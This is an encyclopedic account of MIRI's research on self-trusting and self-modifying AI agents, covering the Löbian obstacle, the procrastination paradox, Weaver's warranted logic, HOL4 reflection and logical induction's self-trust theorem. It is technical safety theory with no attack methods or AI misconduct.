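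Soares wrote that MIRI had tried one easier solution, dividing an agent into parts, and quickly found that it did not help. Another, adding axioms for a finite number of successors, does help, but he thought it would treat a symptom without explaining its cause. He traced the disagreement to two other questions: how hard it would be to make a superhuman AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

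Before the reviews began, Soares wrote down that the self-trust paper had only a 10% chance of a good outside review, and that a few readers might dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem. The outside reviewer praised the paper and correctly explained why the theorem did not rule it out. The advisers also described the paper's purpose accurately, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their doubts about its relevance.

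Yudkowsky had expected that any technique suitable for a real AI would have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that reviewers would think they could have come up with it themselves. He thought that when MIRI's mathematics looked difficult, it was usually because the researchers were still confused. If he was right, technical difficulty is a poor measure of progress, but outsiders had little by which to judge MIRI's progress until it had found some of these simple ideas.

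### Dewey's assessment

In 2017, Dewey published his own views on all of MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent design", its name for research on how an ideal AI should reason and make decisions. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. However, he had found no case where a complete mathematical theory of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He also thought a promising approach would have won more support among AI researchers.

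Dewey gave the research only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, even assuming that it had reached maturity and that hardly anyone had worked on other approaches to safety. His estimate fell to 10% once he took the alternatives into account. He preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

Soares answered with the example of the programming language C, whose designers decided in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. This small decision was still a major source of security flaws decades later. Soares thought that a better theory of reasoning would help AI designers avoid similar mistakes, as probability theory already helps people who work on machine learning.

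Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, because he thought a 10% chance was worth pursuing and few others were likely to pursue it. Later that year, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) called the approach one of the most controversial in the field.

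### A forecast about formal verification

In her 2013 interview with MIRI, Fallenstein predicted that a future AI would prove theorems about all of its own parts. Engineers at the time used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, only for small parts of critical systems such as flight-control software. The prediction surprised Muehlhauser, who understood that verification scaled poorly because the computations became intractable and people had to spend many hours specifying exactly what a program should do. Fallenstein replied that an AI would not get tired of long chains of boring steps. She also thought that designers could build one whose intuitions about code were easy to turn into formal proofs.

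At the time, experts had needed about 20 person-years to verify one operating system kernel, seL4. Large language models can now write proofs that a computer can check, including proofs about software, so Fallenstein was right that AI could take over some of the labor. These models are neural networks trained mostly on text, so writing such proofs did not require an AI designed around formal proof.

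The properties engineers usually verify are much simpler than the ones a self-improving AI would need. A typical proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error, which can be defined exactly. Nobody knows how to define exactly what it means for an AI's actions to be good, so Muehlhauser's concern about specifications still applies.

Proofs about ordinary software do not show that the neural network that wrote them is safe, but Fallenstein's prediction was about an AI that verifies itself. An AI that verifies ordinary software does not have to show that the software would be right to trust proofs found by its successors. The Löbian obstacle therefore does not arise in this work, and faster verification would not remove it.

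## Vingean reflection as an official research agenda, 2014–2015

At the end of 2013, MIRI's research on tiling agents consisted of one long draft paper and a few short write-ups. By early 2015, MIRI had published a research agenda with six topics, including how an agent can trust its successor, now called "Vingean reflection". Meanwhile, Yudkowsky had described a second way for a self-modifying agent to fail. Besides trusting itself too little to approve its successors, an agent can trust itself so much that it puts off its task forever.

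### From a workshop to an agenda

MIRI held its sixth research workshop from December 14 to 20, 2013, according to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*. MIRI's *2013 in Review* counts 13 participants. One theme was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose someone learns that exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ have a certain property. If an unrelated formula picks out one of these numbers, the probability that the number has the property should be 90%. The best method at the time, by Abram Demski, did not give this answer.

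Most of the seven reports in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) concern trust between agents. These include Fallenstein's and Stiennon's results on chains of theories, Yudkowsky's report on what he called the procrastination paradox, and a report by Soares.

Soares had started by explaining other people's results. In late 2013 he posted his walkthrough of the paper on probabilistic logic, and a few days later he posted one of the tiling agents paper, with a list of its typos. The agents in one of that paper's constructions have to believe that set theory is inconsistent, and Soares asked whether a different condition would avoid this. He later added a note that Löb's theorem ruled his condition out.

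In early 2014, MIRI hired four researchers, two of them to work on Friendly AI. That May, Soares and Fallenstein released a joint paper as members of MIRI, and MIRI held a workshop on decision theory and tiling agents for people who had attended earlier workshops (MIRI 2014). By the end of the year, Soares and Fallenstein had written MIRI's research agenda, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests".

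### The place of Vingean reflection in the agenda

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered more for making AI safe than for making it powerful. They left out program verification, although they considered it crucial, because many people already worked on it. They also left out problems that people could safely hand over to an advanced AI. They did not think self-improvement was one of these, but Christiano thought people could leave much of it to the AI.

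Four of the six topics concern how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has:

- **World models.** An agent has to learn about a world that contains it. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from 1964, describes an ideal learner that stands outside the world and receives data from it. Nobody had an equivalent for a learner inside the world.
- **Decision theory.** An agent has to work out what would happen if it took actions that it will not in fact take. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, both will make the same choice, so it should cooperate. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends defecting.
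- **Logical uncertainty.** Someone can know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know where a ball dropped into it will come out, because the calculation takes too long. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already done all such calculations.
- **Vingean reflection.** An agent has to judge a successor that is smarter than it is. Engineers might be able to verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war is a different problem, because the general can invent strategies that nobody anticipated.

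The other two topics are how to build an agent that lets its programmers correct it, and how to give it the right goals.

Soares and Fallenstein granted that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about its successors. This is close to Wei Dai's 2012 suggestion that the reflection problem might be a special case of logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein gave two reasons for studying the reflection problem separately. People make mistakes, so it seemed prudent to check an agent's reasoning where an error would matter most. They also hoped that work on successors would show what a theory of logical uncertainty needed to achieve.

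Soares and Fallenstein argued that theory should come first, using an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a tree of possible moves. This idea seems obvious today, but Poe, an intelligent writer, had missed it. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked an idea of this kind. The example shows that such an idea can be hard to see in advance, but not that studying proof-based agents was the way to find one.

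### Why proofs stood in for high confidence

Soares and Fallenstein planned a longer report on each topic. Fallenstein and Soares published the fourth, "Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents", in January 2015, and MIRI announced it in *New report*. The report reviews the work on proof-based agents and explains why they were still the best model available.

Since a parent cannot predict what a smarter successor will do, it has to reason about the successor in general terms. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched for moves, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win and be good at it.

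The standard theory of rational choice does not accommodate this kind of reasoning. An agent that maximizes expected utility calculates the average value of each action's outcomes. If an action is to build a successor, its outcomes depend on what the successor does, so the agent has to work that out for every situation the successor might face. But if it could do that, the successor would not be smarter than the agent. An agent that uses proofs can avoid this calculation by proving a general statement about every action its successor might take.

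The other reason for using proofs was the need for very high confidence. People already used formal methods for software that had to be extremely reliable, such as autopilots. Soares and Fallenstein thought that an AI might do something similar for its most dangerous decisions, such as rewriting itself, and use ordinary uncertain reasoning for everything else. In the model, a proof therefore represents the strongest assurance the agent can get.

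Many of these problems had reappeared in early probabilistic systems, as Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in reply to the suggestion that an agent that never claims certainty might avoid them. Christiano's probabilistic logic, for example, is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Adding probabilities therefore does not automatically solve the problem, though some other probabilistic system might.

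### An agent that compares its successor with a default

Fallenstein and Soares's paper on self-reference, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), gives a worked model of a self-modifying agent. It builds on work by the AI researchers Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treated an agent's program as an ordinary part of the environment. The agent then chooses to rewrite its program just as it would choose to move a robot's arm, and leaving the program alone means choosing an identical successor. This removes the boundary between an agent and its environment that Yudkowsky had objected to in 2012.

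The agent has a default action for every situation, such as doing nothing. As in the tiling agents paper, an untrusted suggester can propose another action, here with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Without a valid proof, the agent takes the default. As long as the agent's theory proves only true statements, the agent never does worse in expected utility than its default.

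Now suppose that the suggester proposes a rewrite. The new version would work in the same way, with its own default actions and its own suggester. To accept the rewrite, the agent has to reason as follows:

1. If the new version always took its own default actions, the result would be at least as good as my present default.
2. The new version departs from its default only when it has proved that another action is at least as good.
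3. Whatever it has proved is true.
4. So the new version will do at least as well as its default, and therefore at least as well as mine.

The first step depends on the world, and the second follows from the new program, though the model allows some chance that the machine breaks down and stops running it. The third step is the soundness schema, where the Löbian obstacle arises. If both versions used the same theory and it included step 3 as an axiom, Löb's theorem would let the agent prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new default. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, the new default would be the worst of all possible policies.

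The model shows another difficulty for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which by default continues unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine might later accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one possible. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is better than continuing unchanged.

In December 2014, MIRI (2014) released a follow-up by Soares, *Tiling agents in causal graphs*. It studies the same kind of agent in an environment described by a causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which others.

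### The procrastination paradox

An agent wants to press a button at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program. Its default is to press, so it waits only if it can prove that it will still press the button later. Suppose it also trusts its own proofs. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I wait now. At the next step, I will either press the button or wait again.
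2. If I press it, I will have achieved my goal.
3. If I wait again, I will have proved that I will still press the button later.
4. Whatever I prove is true, so I will indeed press it later.
5. I will press the button in either case, so I may wait now.

The agent waits. At the next step it finds the same proof and waits again, and it never presses the button.

The mistake comes from step 4, where the agent assumes that its own theory proves only true statements. The first three steps only describe the program. Each proof in the series relies on a later one, and none depends on anyone pressing the button. The argument also requires that the series never end.

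Löb's theorem prevents an agent that uses ordinary set theory from taking step 4, so the agent finds no proof that waiting is acceptable and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the Löbian obstacle prevents the procrastination paradox in set theory. A good solution to the obstacle has to let an agent trust its successors enough to approve them without bringing the paradox back.

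A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations, which seem very unlikely. Fallenstein had expected a similar objection from Yudkowsky. She agreed that the world is probably finite, but replied in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* that standard mathematics can describe infinite worlds precisely. If a method of self-trust gives a false result in such a world, one can often turn that failure into a proof that the method is inconsistent. Her reply explains why the paradox is a useful test for a formal theory, but it does not show that a real AI, which will usually have deadlines, would procrastinate.

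### What each repair gives up

The paradox also provides a way to compare the repairs from 2012 and 2013. In the simplest repair, each agent uses a weaker theory than its parent. An agent that uses T₇ can wait and leave the button to a successor that uses T₆, which can leave it to one that uses T₅, and so on. The agent that uses T₀ cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button after seven delays. Weakening the theory at each step ends the delays, but it also limits the agent to seven rewrites.

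Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain of theories fails the test. In this chain, the theory U₀ trusts U₁ about every statement, U₁ trusts U₂, and so on. An agent that uses U₀ can prove that its successor will either press the button or have a proof in U₁ that a later agent will. Because the agent trusts U₁, it waits, and each successor waits for the same reason, so nobody ever presses the button. The theories are consistent, but each proves the false statement that somebody will press the button. Yudkowsky's workshop report used the paradox to argue against chains of this kind.

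Fallenstein's chain of true theories passes the test. Each theory can infer a claim from the next theory's proof of it only if a finite calculation could refute the claim. "Somebody will press the button eventually" is not such a claim, so the first agent cannot rely on a later one and presses the button itself. If the agents only need somebody to press it by step 100, they may put the task off, but somebody still presses it by then, because a theory that proves only truths cannot justify waiting at step 100.

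Fallenstein and Soares extended this chain to agents that add up rewards over time. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before, a long enough calculation will show when one plan is worse than another, because the remaining steps soon count for too little to close the gap. A finite calculation could therefore refute the claim that a plan is at least as good as the default if it is false, and a parent can trust its successor's proof of that claim. But the agent has to give less and less weight to the distant future, so it can't have a goal like pressing the button, which is worth just as much after a billion years.

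The method with κ, the number that the agent's theory never specifies, also passes. If the agent must prove that it will press the button within κ steps, it cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, because its theory does not rule out that κ is 0, in which case it has to press now. This possibility caused no trouble in Quirrell's game because no program can self-destruct in zero rounds. An agent using the method can postpone checking that something bad will never happen, but it cannot postpone a required action. One of Fallenstein's workshop reports also describes a version of the method in which the agents lose mathematical strength after all.

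### Warranted but not necessarily true

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, took a different approach to the problem in his response to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He attended the first day of the December workshop and gave a tutorial on this approach.

He started from the suggestion that an agent that may act once it has proved an action safe could also be allowed to act once it has proved that a proof of safety *exists*, or that a proof of the existence of a proof exists, and so on. The agent could then use a theorem it sees on another computer's screen without checking the proof line by line.

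Fallenstein and Yudkowsky noticed a gap that appears when the other computer follows the same policy and displays a theorem whenever it has a proof at any of these levels. The agent then knows that the theorem is provable at some level but not which one, so it still cannot use the theorem. Fallenstein came to think that the agent should not use the theorem in this case. If the computer displayed the level as well, the agent could use it. A computer that had copied the theorem from another screen showing level 1,584 would have to display at least 1,585. Anyone who traced the theorem back would see the number fall at each step, though the theories would not get weaker, and would eventually reach a computer that had proved it.

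Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, described two other gaps. In the first, an agent may prove that either A is true or A has a proof, without being able to prove either one separately. It ought to be able to act in either case. The second gap, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had discussed, is between knowing that every case of a statement has a proof and proving the general statement.

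Weaver showed that no consistent theory at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can always infer a general statement from a proof that it proves every case. One counterexample is the statement "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in this theory". The theory can show that it proves this for every n, because either a calculation confirms that n does not encode such a proof, or n does encode one and the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory could then infer the general statement, it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theory with κ allows the inference only if κ is greater than 0, which the theory cannot prove.

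Weaver's solution distinguishes a claim's being *true* from its being *warranted*, meaning that it has a perfect rational justification. He added a symbol for "warranted" to the language, with rules that include these:

- If A, then A is warranted.
- If A is warranted and "if A, then B" is warranted, then B is warranted.
- If every case of a statement is warranted, so is the general statement.

He left out the rule that whatever is warranted is true, because it would validate every justification, including any that had used the rule itself. He also left out the assumption that every claim is either warranted or not, because two justifications might depend on each other.

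One more axiom states that the theory's main axioms are warranted. The theory can then prove, by an argument that covers each line of a proof, that everything it proves is warranted. It can also prove that the statement of its own consistency is warranted. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the theory cannot conclude from this that it is consistent. Löb's argument fails for the same reason, since it needs a step from "X is provable" to X, and Weaver's theory can only get from "X is provable" to "X is warranted".

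A new rule also lets the agent act on "A is warranted" whenever it may act on A. With this rule, the agent can use the theorem on the screen, and both gaps that Weaver described are closed. Weaver also proved that the rule is safe for arithmetic, in the sense that if the original theory proves only truths, the enlarged theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is warranted.

### Why the idea works less well for agents that act

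Weaver's solution suits an assistant that proves theorems and leaves the decisions to the agent. A successor that acts for itself is harder to handle, because its parent has to approve all of its future judgments in advance. Weaver first suggested forbidding the successor to act. For an agent that rewrites itself, this might mean preventing it from changing parts of its program, much like the fixed boundary in Yudkowsky's 2004 patch.

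He also constructed a chain of agents that do act. He used degrees of warrant: a claim is warranted to degree 2 if it is warranted that it is warranted, and so on. The first agent acts once it has proved that its action makes success warranted to degree κ₁. The second agent uses degree κ₂, the third κ₃, and each number is one less than the number before. The first agent can approve the second as follows:

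1. My successor acts only when it has proved that its action makes success warranted to degree κ₂.
2. Whatever our theory proves is warranted.
3. My successor will take some action.
4. So success is warranted to degree κ₂ + 1, which is κ₁, and I may activate my successor.

All the agents use the same theory, so their mathematics does not get weaker. But ordinary whole numbers cannot keep decreasing forever, so in an endless chain the numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … cannot all be ordinary. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number. He thought any solution would probably have this odd feature unless somebody changed the problem.

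The chain also allows procrastination. The third step requires only that the successor take some action, which can be activating another agent. If every agent does this, each activation passes the test and nobody achieves the goal. No agent has proved anything false about the goal itself, since each has proved only that success is warranted to some degree. Weaver's distinction therefore solves the problem of using other reasoners' theorems much better than the problem of approving successors.

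### Reflection in a theorem prover

All of these results were arguments on paper. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, put part of the theory into HOL4, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a formal language that can describe functions and sets as well as individual objects.

Kumar and others had already defined a copy of HOL inside HOL. The inner copy's statements are strings of symbols to the outer system. They had also proved, and checked by computer, that every statement provable in the inner copy is true in every model, meaning every interpretation of the inner copy's symbols that satisfies its axioms. To conclude from this that X holds whenever its inner version is provable, Fallenstein and Kumar needed a model in which the inner version of X means the same as X.

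They wrote a program that constructs such a model. It breaks a statement into parts and proves that each inner expression means the same as its outer counterpart. For almost any statement X, it can then produce a checked proof of "if the inner copy proves X, then X". This took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proofs.

By Gödel's theorem, the outer system has to assume something that the inner one does not. Here it assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. With only this assumption, the outer system can trust the inner one, but the inner one cannot trust a further copy in the same way, which is the familiar step from T₁ down to T₀.

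Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If updates cannot change the code that checks new updates, one level of trust is enough. If they can, every version must be able to trust the proofs that the next version will accept.

For this case, they used a form of Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism called model polymorphism. The system installs an update only if it comes with a proof of the following statement:

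**For every number t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then this version is safe for t further updates.**

A theorem checked in HOL4 lets the outer system use such a proof. If the proof exists, then for every *t*, *t* + 1 nested cardinals are enough to guarantee that the new version is safe for *t* updates. Installing the new version is itself an update, so with *t* + 1 cardinals the current system is safe for *t* + 1 updates. The number of cardinals again equals the number of updates, as in Quirrell's game. The designer of the next version can repeat the argument.

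This version does not need the constant κ, because t is an ordinary variable. But concluding that the system is safe forever requires assuming that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar pointed out that this assumption follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that set theorists often study.

Fallenstein and Kumar checked the principles of trust in HOL4, but left "safe" as a placeholder for whatever property a designer might want. Their simple example was a statement that one number does not equal another number plus one. They did not build the operating system or any other program that rewrites itself, and left a self-modifying, self-verifying system to future work.

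Fallenstein and Kumar also proposed a theorem prover that could improve itself. An existing prover called Milawa can replace its own proof checker after proving that the new checker accepts only statements that the old one could also prove. This is essentially the test that Wei Dai had proposed in 2004. Their method could allow a new checker that accepts statements the old one could not prove, provided that the old one had proved that everything the new one accepts is true. The practical benefit was unclear. They cited a 1995 review by the computer scientist John Harrison, who found that reflection sometimes made proofs much faster but found no evidence that it had ever made an infeasible proof technique feasible. When MIRI answered Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, it had an intern working on similar methods in another formal language and was looking for a full-time researcher to continue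 the work.

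## Logical induction and what it did for self-trust

By 2015, MIRI's researchers knew several ways around the Löbian obstacle, but each had a drawback, such as having to believe that set theory is inconsistent. Human mathematicians seem to trust their own reasoning without such drawbacks. A mathematician who starts on a hard problem expects to understand it better in a year, though she cannot prove that her reasoning is sound.

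This was one reason to study logical uncertainty, which was already on MIRI's agenda. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written by five MIRI researchers, presented an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. One of their requirements was self-trust, meaning that a good reasoner should expect its later beliefs about a problem to be more accurate than its present ones. They noted that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for systems of formal proof, but that mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well most of the time.

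Ordinary probability theory could not provide this, because it does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that the digit is a 7, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

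### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day and has to buy and sell at those prices. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain everything that Peano arithmetic can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to set good prices for statements long before their proofs appear.

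The other participants are traders, which are programs that produce a strategy for each day. A strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. Each program must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then. From that day on, every share it buys for 50 cents is immediately worth $1, so its profits grow without limit.

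A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves or refutes. Suppose it buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the theorem prover then publishes "A or B", the holdings are worth at least $10, whichever of the two is true. To count such gains, the definition values a trader's holdings under every way of labeling statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is:

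**No trader that runs in polynomial time exploits the market.**

A computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion weakens an older standard of rationality, which says that nobody should be able to construct bets that are certain to lose a reasoner money. Only a reasoner who knew all of mathematics could meet that standard, because anyone who knew a theorem the reasoner didn't could bet on it and win.

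### How the algorithm sets prices

Prices depend on traders' orders, which in turn depend on prices, and this circularity can leave the market without a workable price. One example is a statement that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, its shares pay $1, so everyone should buy, and at 50 cents or more they pay nothing, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the market.

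The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must make no trade at some price in between. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision.

The algorithm sets each day's prices in three steps:

1. **It gives traders budgets.** It goes through a list of all polynomial-time traders, adding one a day. For every whole number b, it makes a version of each trader that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than b dollars.
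2. **It combines them into one firm.** The version of trader k with budget b makes up a fraction 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ of the firm's trading. These fractions shrink so quickly that the whole firm can never lose more than $2.
3. **It finds prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.** Imagine raising the price of each statement by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches through fractions until it comes close enough to limit the firm's gain on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars.

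The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1. If a polynomial-time trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted versions could too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that version's profits, which would grow without limit, while its other traders could lose at most $2 in total. The firm would then gain more than $1, which is impossible, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

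### What the inductor learns about its own theory

The algorithm directly enforces only that the prices are computable and that no efficient trader exploits them, but Garrabrant and colleagues derived ten further properties from this, many of them about patterns. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though no single proof covers all inputs. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that the program outputs one of these numbers on input n. This probability approaches 1 as n grows, even if running the program on input n would take far longer than n days. Otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying these claims at low prices and waiting for them to be proved.

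The inductor learns to trust Peano arithmetic in the same way. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor becomes confident by day n that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols. An inductor given only theorems of Peano arithmetic can also come to trust a stronger theory, such as set theory, for proofs of any such length, if that theory is consistent. Proof-based agents, by contrast, could fully trust only theories weaker than their own.

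This trust is only partial. The inductor's probability for the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 0 or 1, because Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute it. Some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable, because no computable method can have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit and also become certain of every general statement that holds in all its cases.

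The inductor also learns its own current probabilities, with an error that shrinks toward zero. The probabilistic logic of 2012 had similar self-knowledge but was not computable. For a sequence of sentences, each equivalent to "my probability for this sentence today is below 80%", the inductor's probabilities approach 80%.

### The self-trust theorem

Let P_now(X) be the inductor's present probability for a statement X, and P_later(X) its probability on some later day. The self-trust theorem says roughly:

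**P_now(X, given that P_later(X) > p) ≳ p**

If the inductor supposes that it will later give X a probability above p, its current probability for X under that supposition is at least about p. This holds even if it currently thinks X is unlikely.

For the exact version, replace the condition "P_later(X) > p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 when the later probability is p or less, and rises continuously to 1 just above p. Count X as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and let E_now stand for the inductor's present expectation. Then:

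**E_now(X · w) ≳ p · E_now(w)**

The theorem applies to a sequence of statements, one per day, that a program can generate in polynomial time. The symbol ≳ means that the left side may be less than the right, but by an amount that approaches zero as the days pass.

Suppose X is the claim that a long calculation will give an even number, and the inductor currently gives it a probability of 40%. The inductor assigns a 30% chance to this probability being 96% in a hundred days, and a 70% chance to it being 16%. The average of these is 0.3 × 96% + 0.7 × 16% = 40%, which is its present probability. Another theorem in the paper shows that the present probability and the expected later one must agree in the limit. Now let p be 95%. The inductor assigns a 30% chance to its later probability being above 95%, so it must now give a probability of at least about 0.95 × 30% = 28.5% to X being true *and*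 its later probability being above 95%. Dividing by 30% gives a probability of at least about 95% for X, given that the later probability is above 95%.

The inductor does not need to have the result of the calculation in advance, or to identify which steps will change its probabilities. A parent agent is in a similar position when it has to rely on a successor's conclusions without seeing the proofs.

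The inductor's self-trust comes from trading in its market. Besides shares in X, traders can trade a claim that pays whatever price X will have on a later day. On that day, the inductor can estimate its own current prices accurately, so the claim and a share in X have almost the same price. If their prices were predictably different today, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one and reverse both trades later at a profit. Since no efficient trader can keep doing this, today's price of X must match today's expectation of its later price.

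### Why Löb's theorem does not forbid this

Löb's theorem applies to a system that proves "if I prove X, then X". The inductor's trust in itself is weaker, since it allows a 5% chance that a statement to which it will later assign 95% probability is false. Löb's argument therefore fails, as it does for Christiano's probabilistic logic. If X is a false statement such as "3 + 3 = 8", the argument's self-referential sentence, L, amounts to "I will later give L a probability below 95%".

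The inductor cannot become certain of L, because then L would be false. Its probability for L settles very close to 95%, and its probability for "3 + 3 = 8" stays near zero.

The same sentence shows why the theorem needs the weight w. If the later probability of L is at least 95%, then L is false. A theorem with a sharp threshold would require the inductor to assign L a probability of about 95% in that case, so the theorem would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a 50% version of the sentence. The inductor assigns it a very low probability given that its later probability will be exactly 50%, but about 50% given only that its later probability will be *extremely close* to 50%. The weight softens the threshold, so the inductor can depart from its later probabilities on paradoxical sentences while trusting them on others. Little is lost in practice, because few decisions depend on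 whether a probability is exactly 95% or slightly higher.

A much larger limitation is that the guarantee holds only in the limit. The theorem does not bound the error on any particular day, and the known bounds on how fast the error shrinks are poor. The inductor's early beliefs can be absurd. On day 17, it might assign a probability of 12% to "A and B" but only 1% to B alone, so the usual formula for the probability of A given B yields 1,200%. The definition of conditional probability for inductors therefore has to cap the result at 100%.

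Fallenstein had wanted a risk of failure below one in 100 billion for each rewrite. A guarantee that errors eventually become small cannot show that a rewrite the agent is considering today meets that standard. Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues added that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. An engineer who wanted to know why its beliefs about a successor had changed would have to examine the combined orders of many traders.

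### Trusting beliefs and trusting choices

The theorem also concerns only the same inductor on a later day, and a successor may have a different design. An inductor can learn to trust another source by checking its record. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verified enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to trust new ones. An inductor will come to trust a polynomial-time program that outputs only theorems, even when the proofs are far out of reach. But this takes a long record of claims that somebody eventually proves, and a parent may have to decide whether to trust a successor that has no record yet.

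Even complete trust in a successor's beliefs would not be enough to approve it, because a successor also makes choices. A driver at noon may be sure that she will judge the traffic better at five o'clock, but still doubt that she will take the faster road, because she usually prefers the scenic one. A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions, so its self-trust theorem covers only beliefs. To get a tiling agent, someone has to add a rule for choosing actions and show that the agent would want its successors to keep following that rule.

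Beliefs about mathematics are easier to correct than beliefs about choices. If the inductor misprices a provable statement, the proof eventually appears and traders profit from the mistake. If an agent wrongly thinks an action would be disastrous, it never takes the action and never finds out. This problem is especially serious for self-modification, because an agent may have rarely or never rewritten its own code.

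### A partial tiling theorem

A 2018 attempt to build a tiling agent from a logical inductor partly succeeded. Every day, the agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. A known formula gives the utility of any infinite sequence of actions, and a long enough initial run of actions determines that utility to any desired accuracy. The agent uses the inductor to estimate the utility of taking each action today and then continuing as usual, and it takes the action with the higher estimate. The inductor's traders can see all of the agent's past actions.

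Later actions affect the total less and less, so any two plans would eventually look equally good. The construction therefore rescales utility each day so the current choice still matters.

Now suppose the agent could hand control to another program, B, for a fixed number of days. The theorem says that in the limit the agent sees no advantage in doing so. For two days, the argument runs as follows:

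1. If B controls only today's action, the agent cannot expect to gain, because it would itself take whichever action looks better today.
2. If B controls today and tomorrow, the agent's estimate of this plan today matches what it expects to estimate tomorrow. This is the inductor's trust in its later beliefs.
3. Tomorrow, after B's first action, the agent would again take whichever action looked better, so it would not expect B's second action to be an improvement on its own.
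4. Two days of B therefore look no better than one, and one day looks no better than none.

The proof extends this to any fixed number of days, though one step is only sketched. It combines trust in beliefs (step 2) with a rule for choices (steps 1 and 3). This gives a limited kind of tiling, in which the agent prefers its own way of choosing to certain alternatives.

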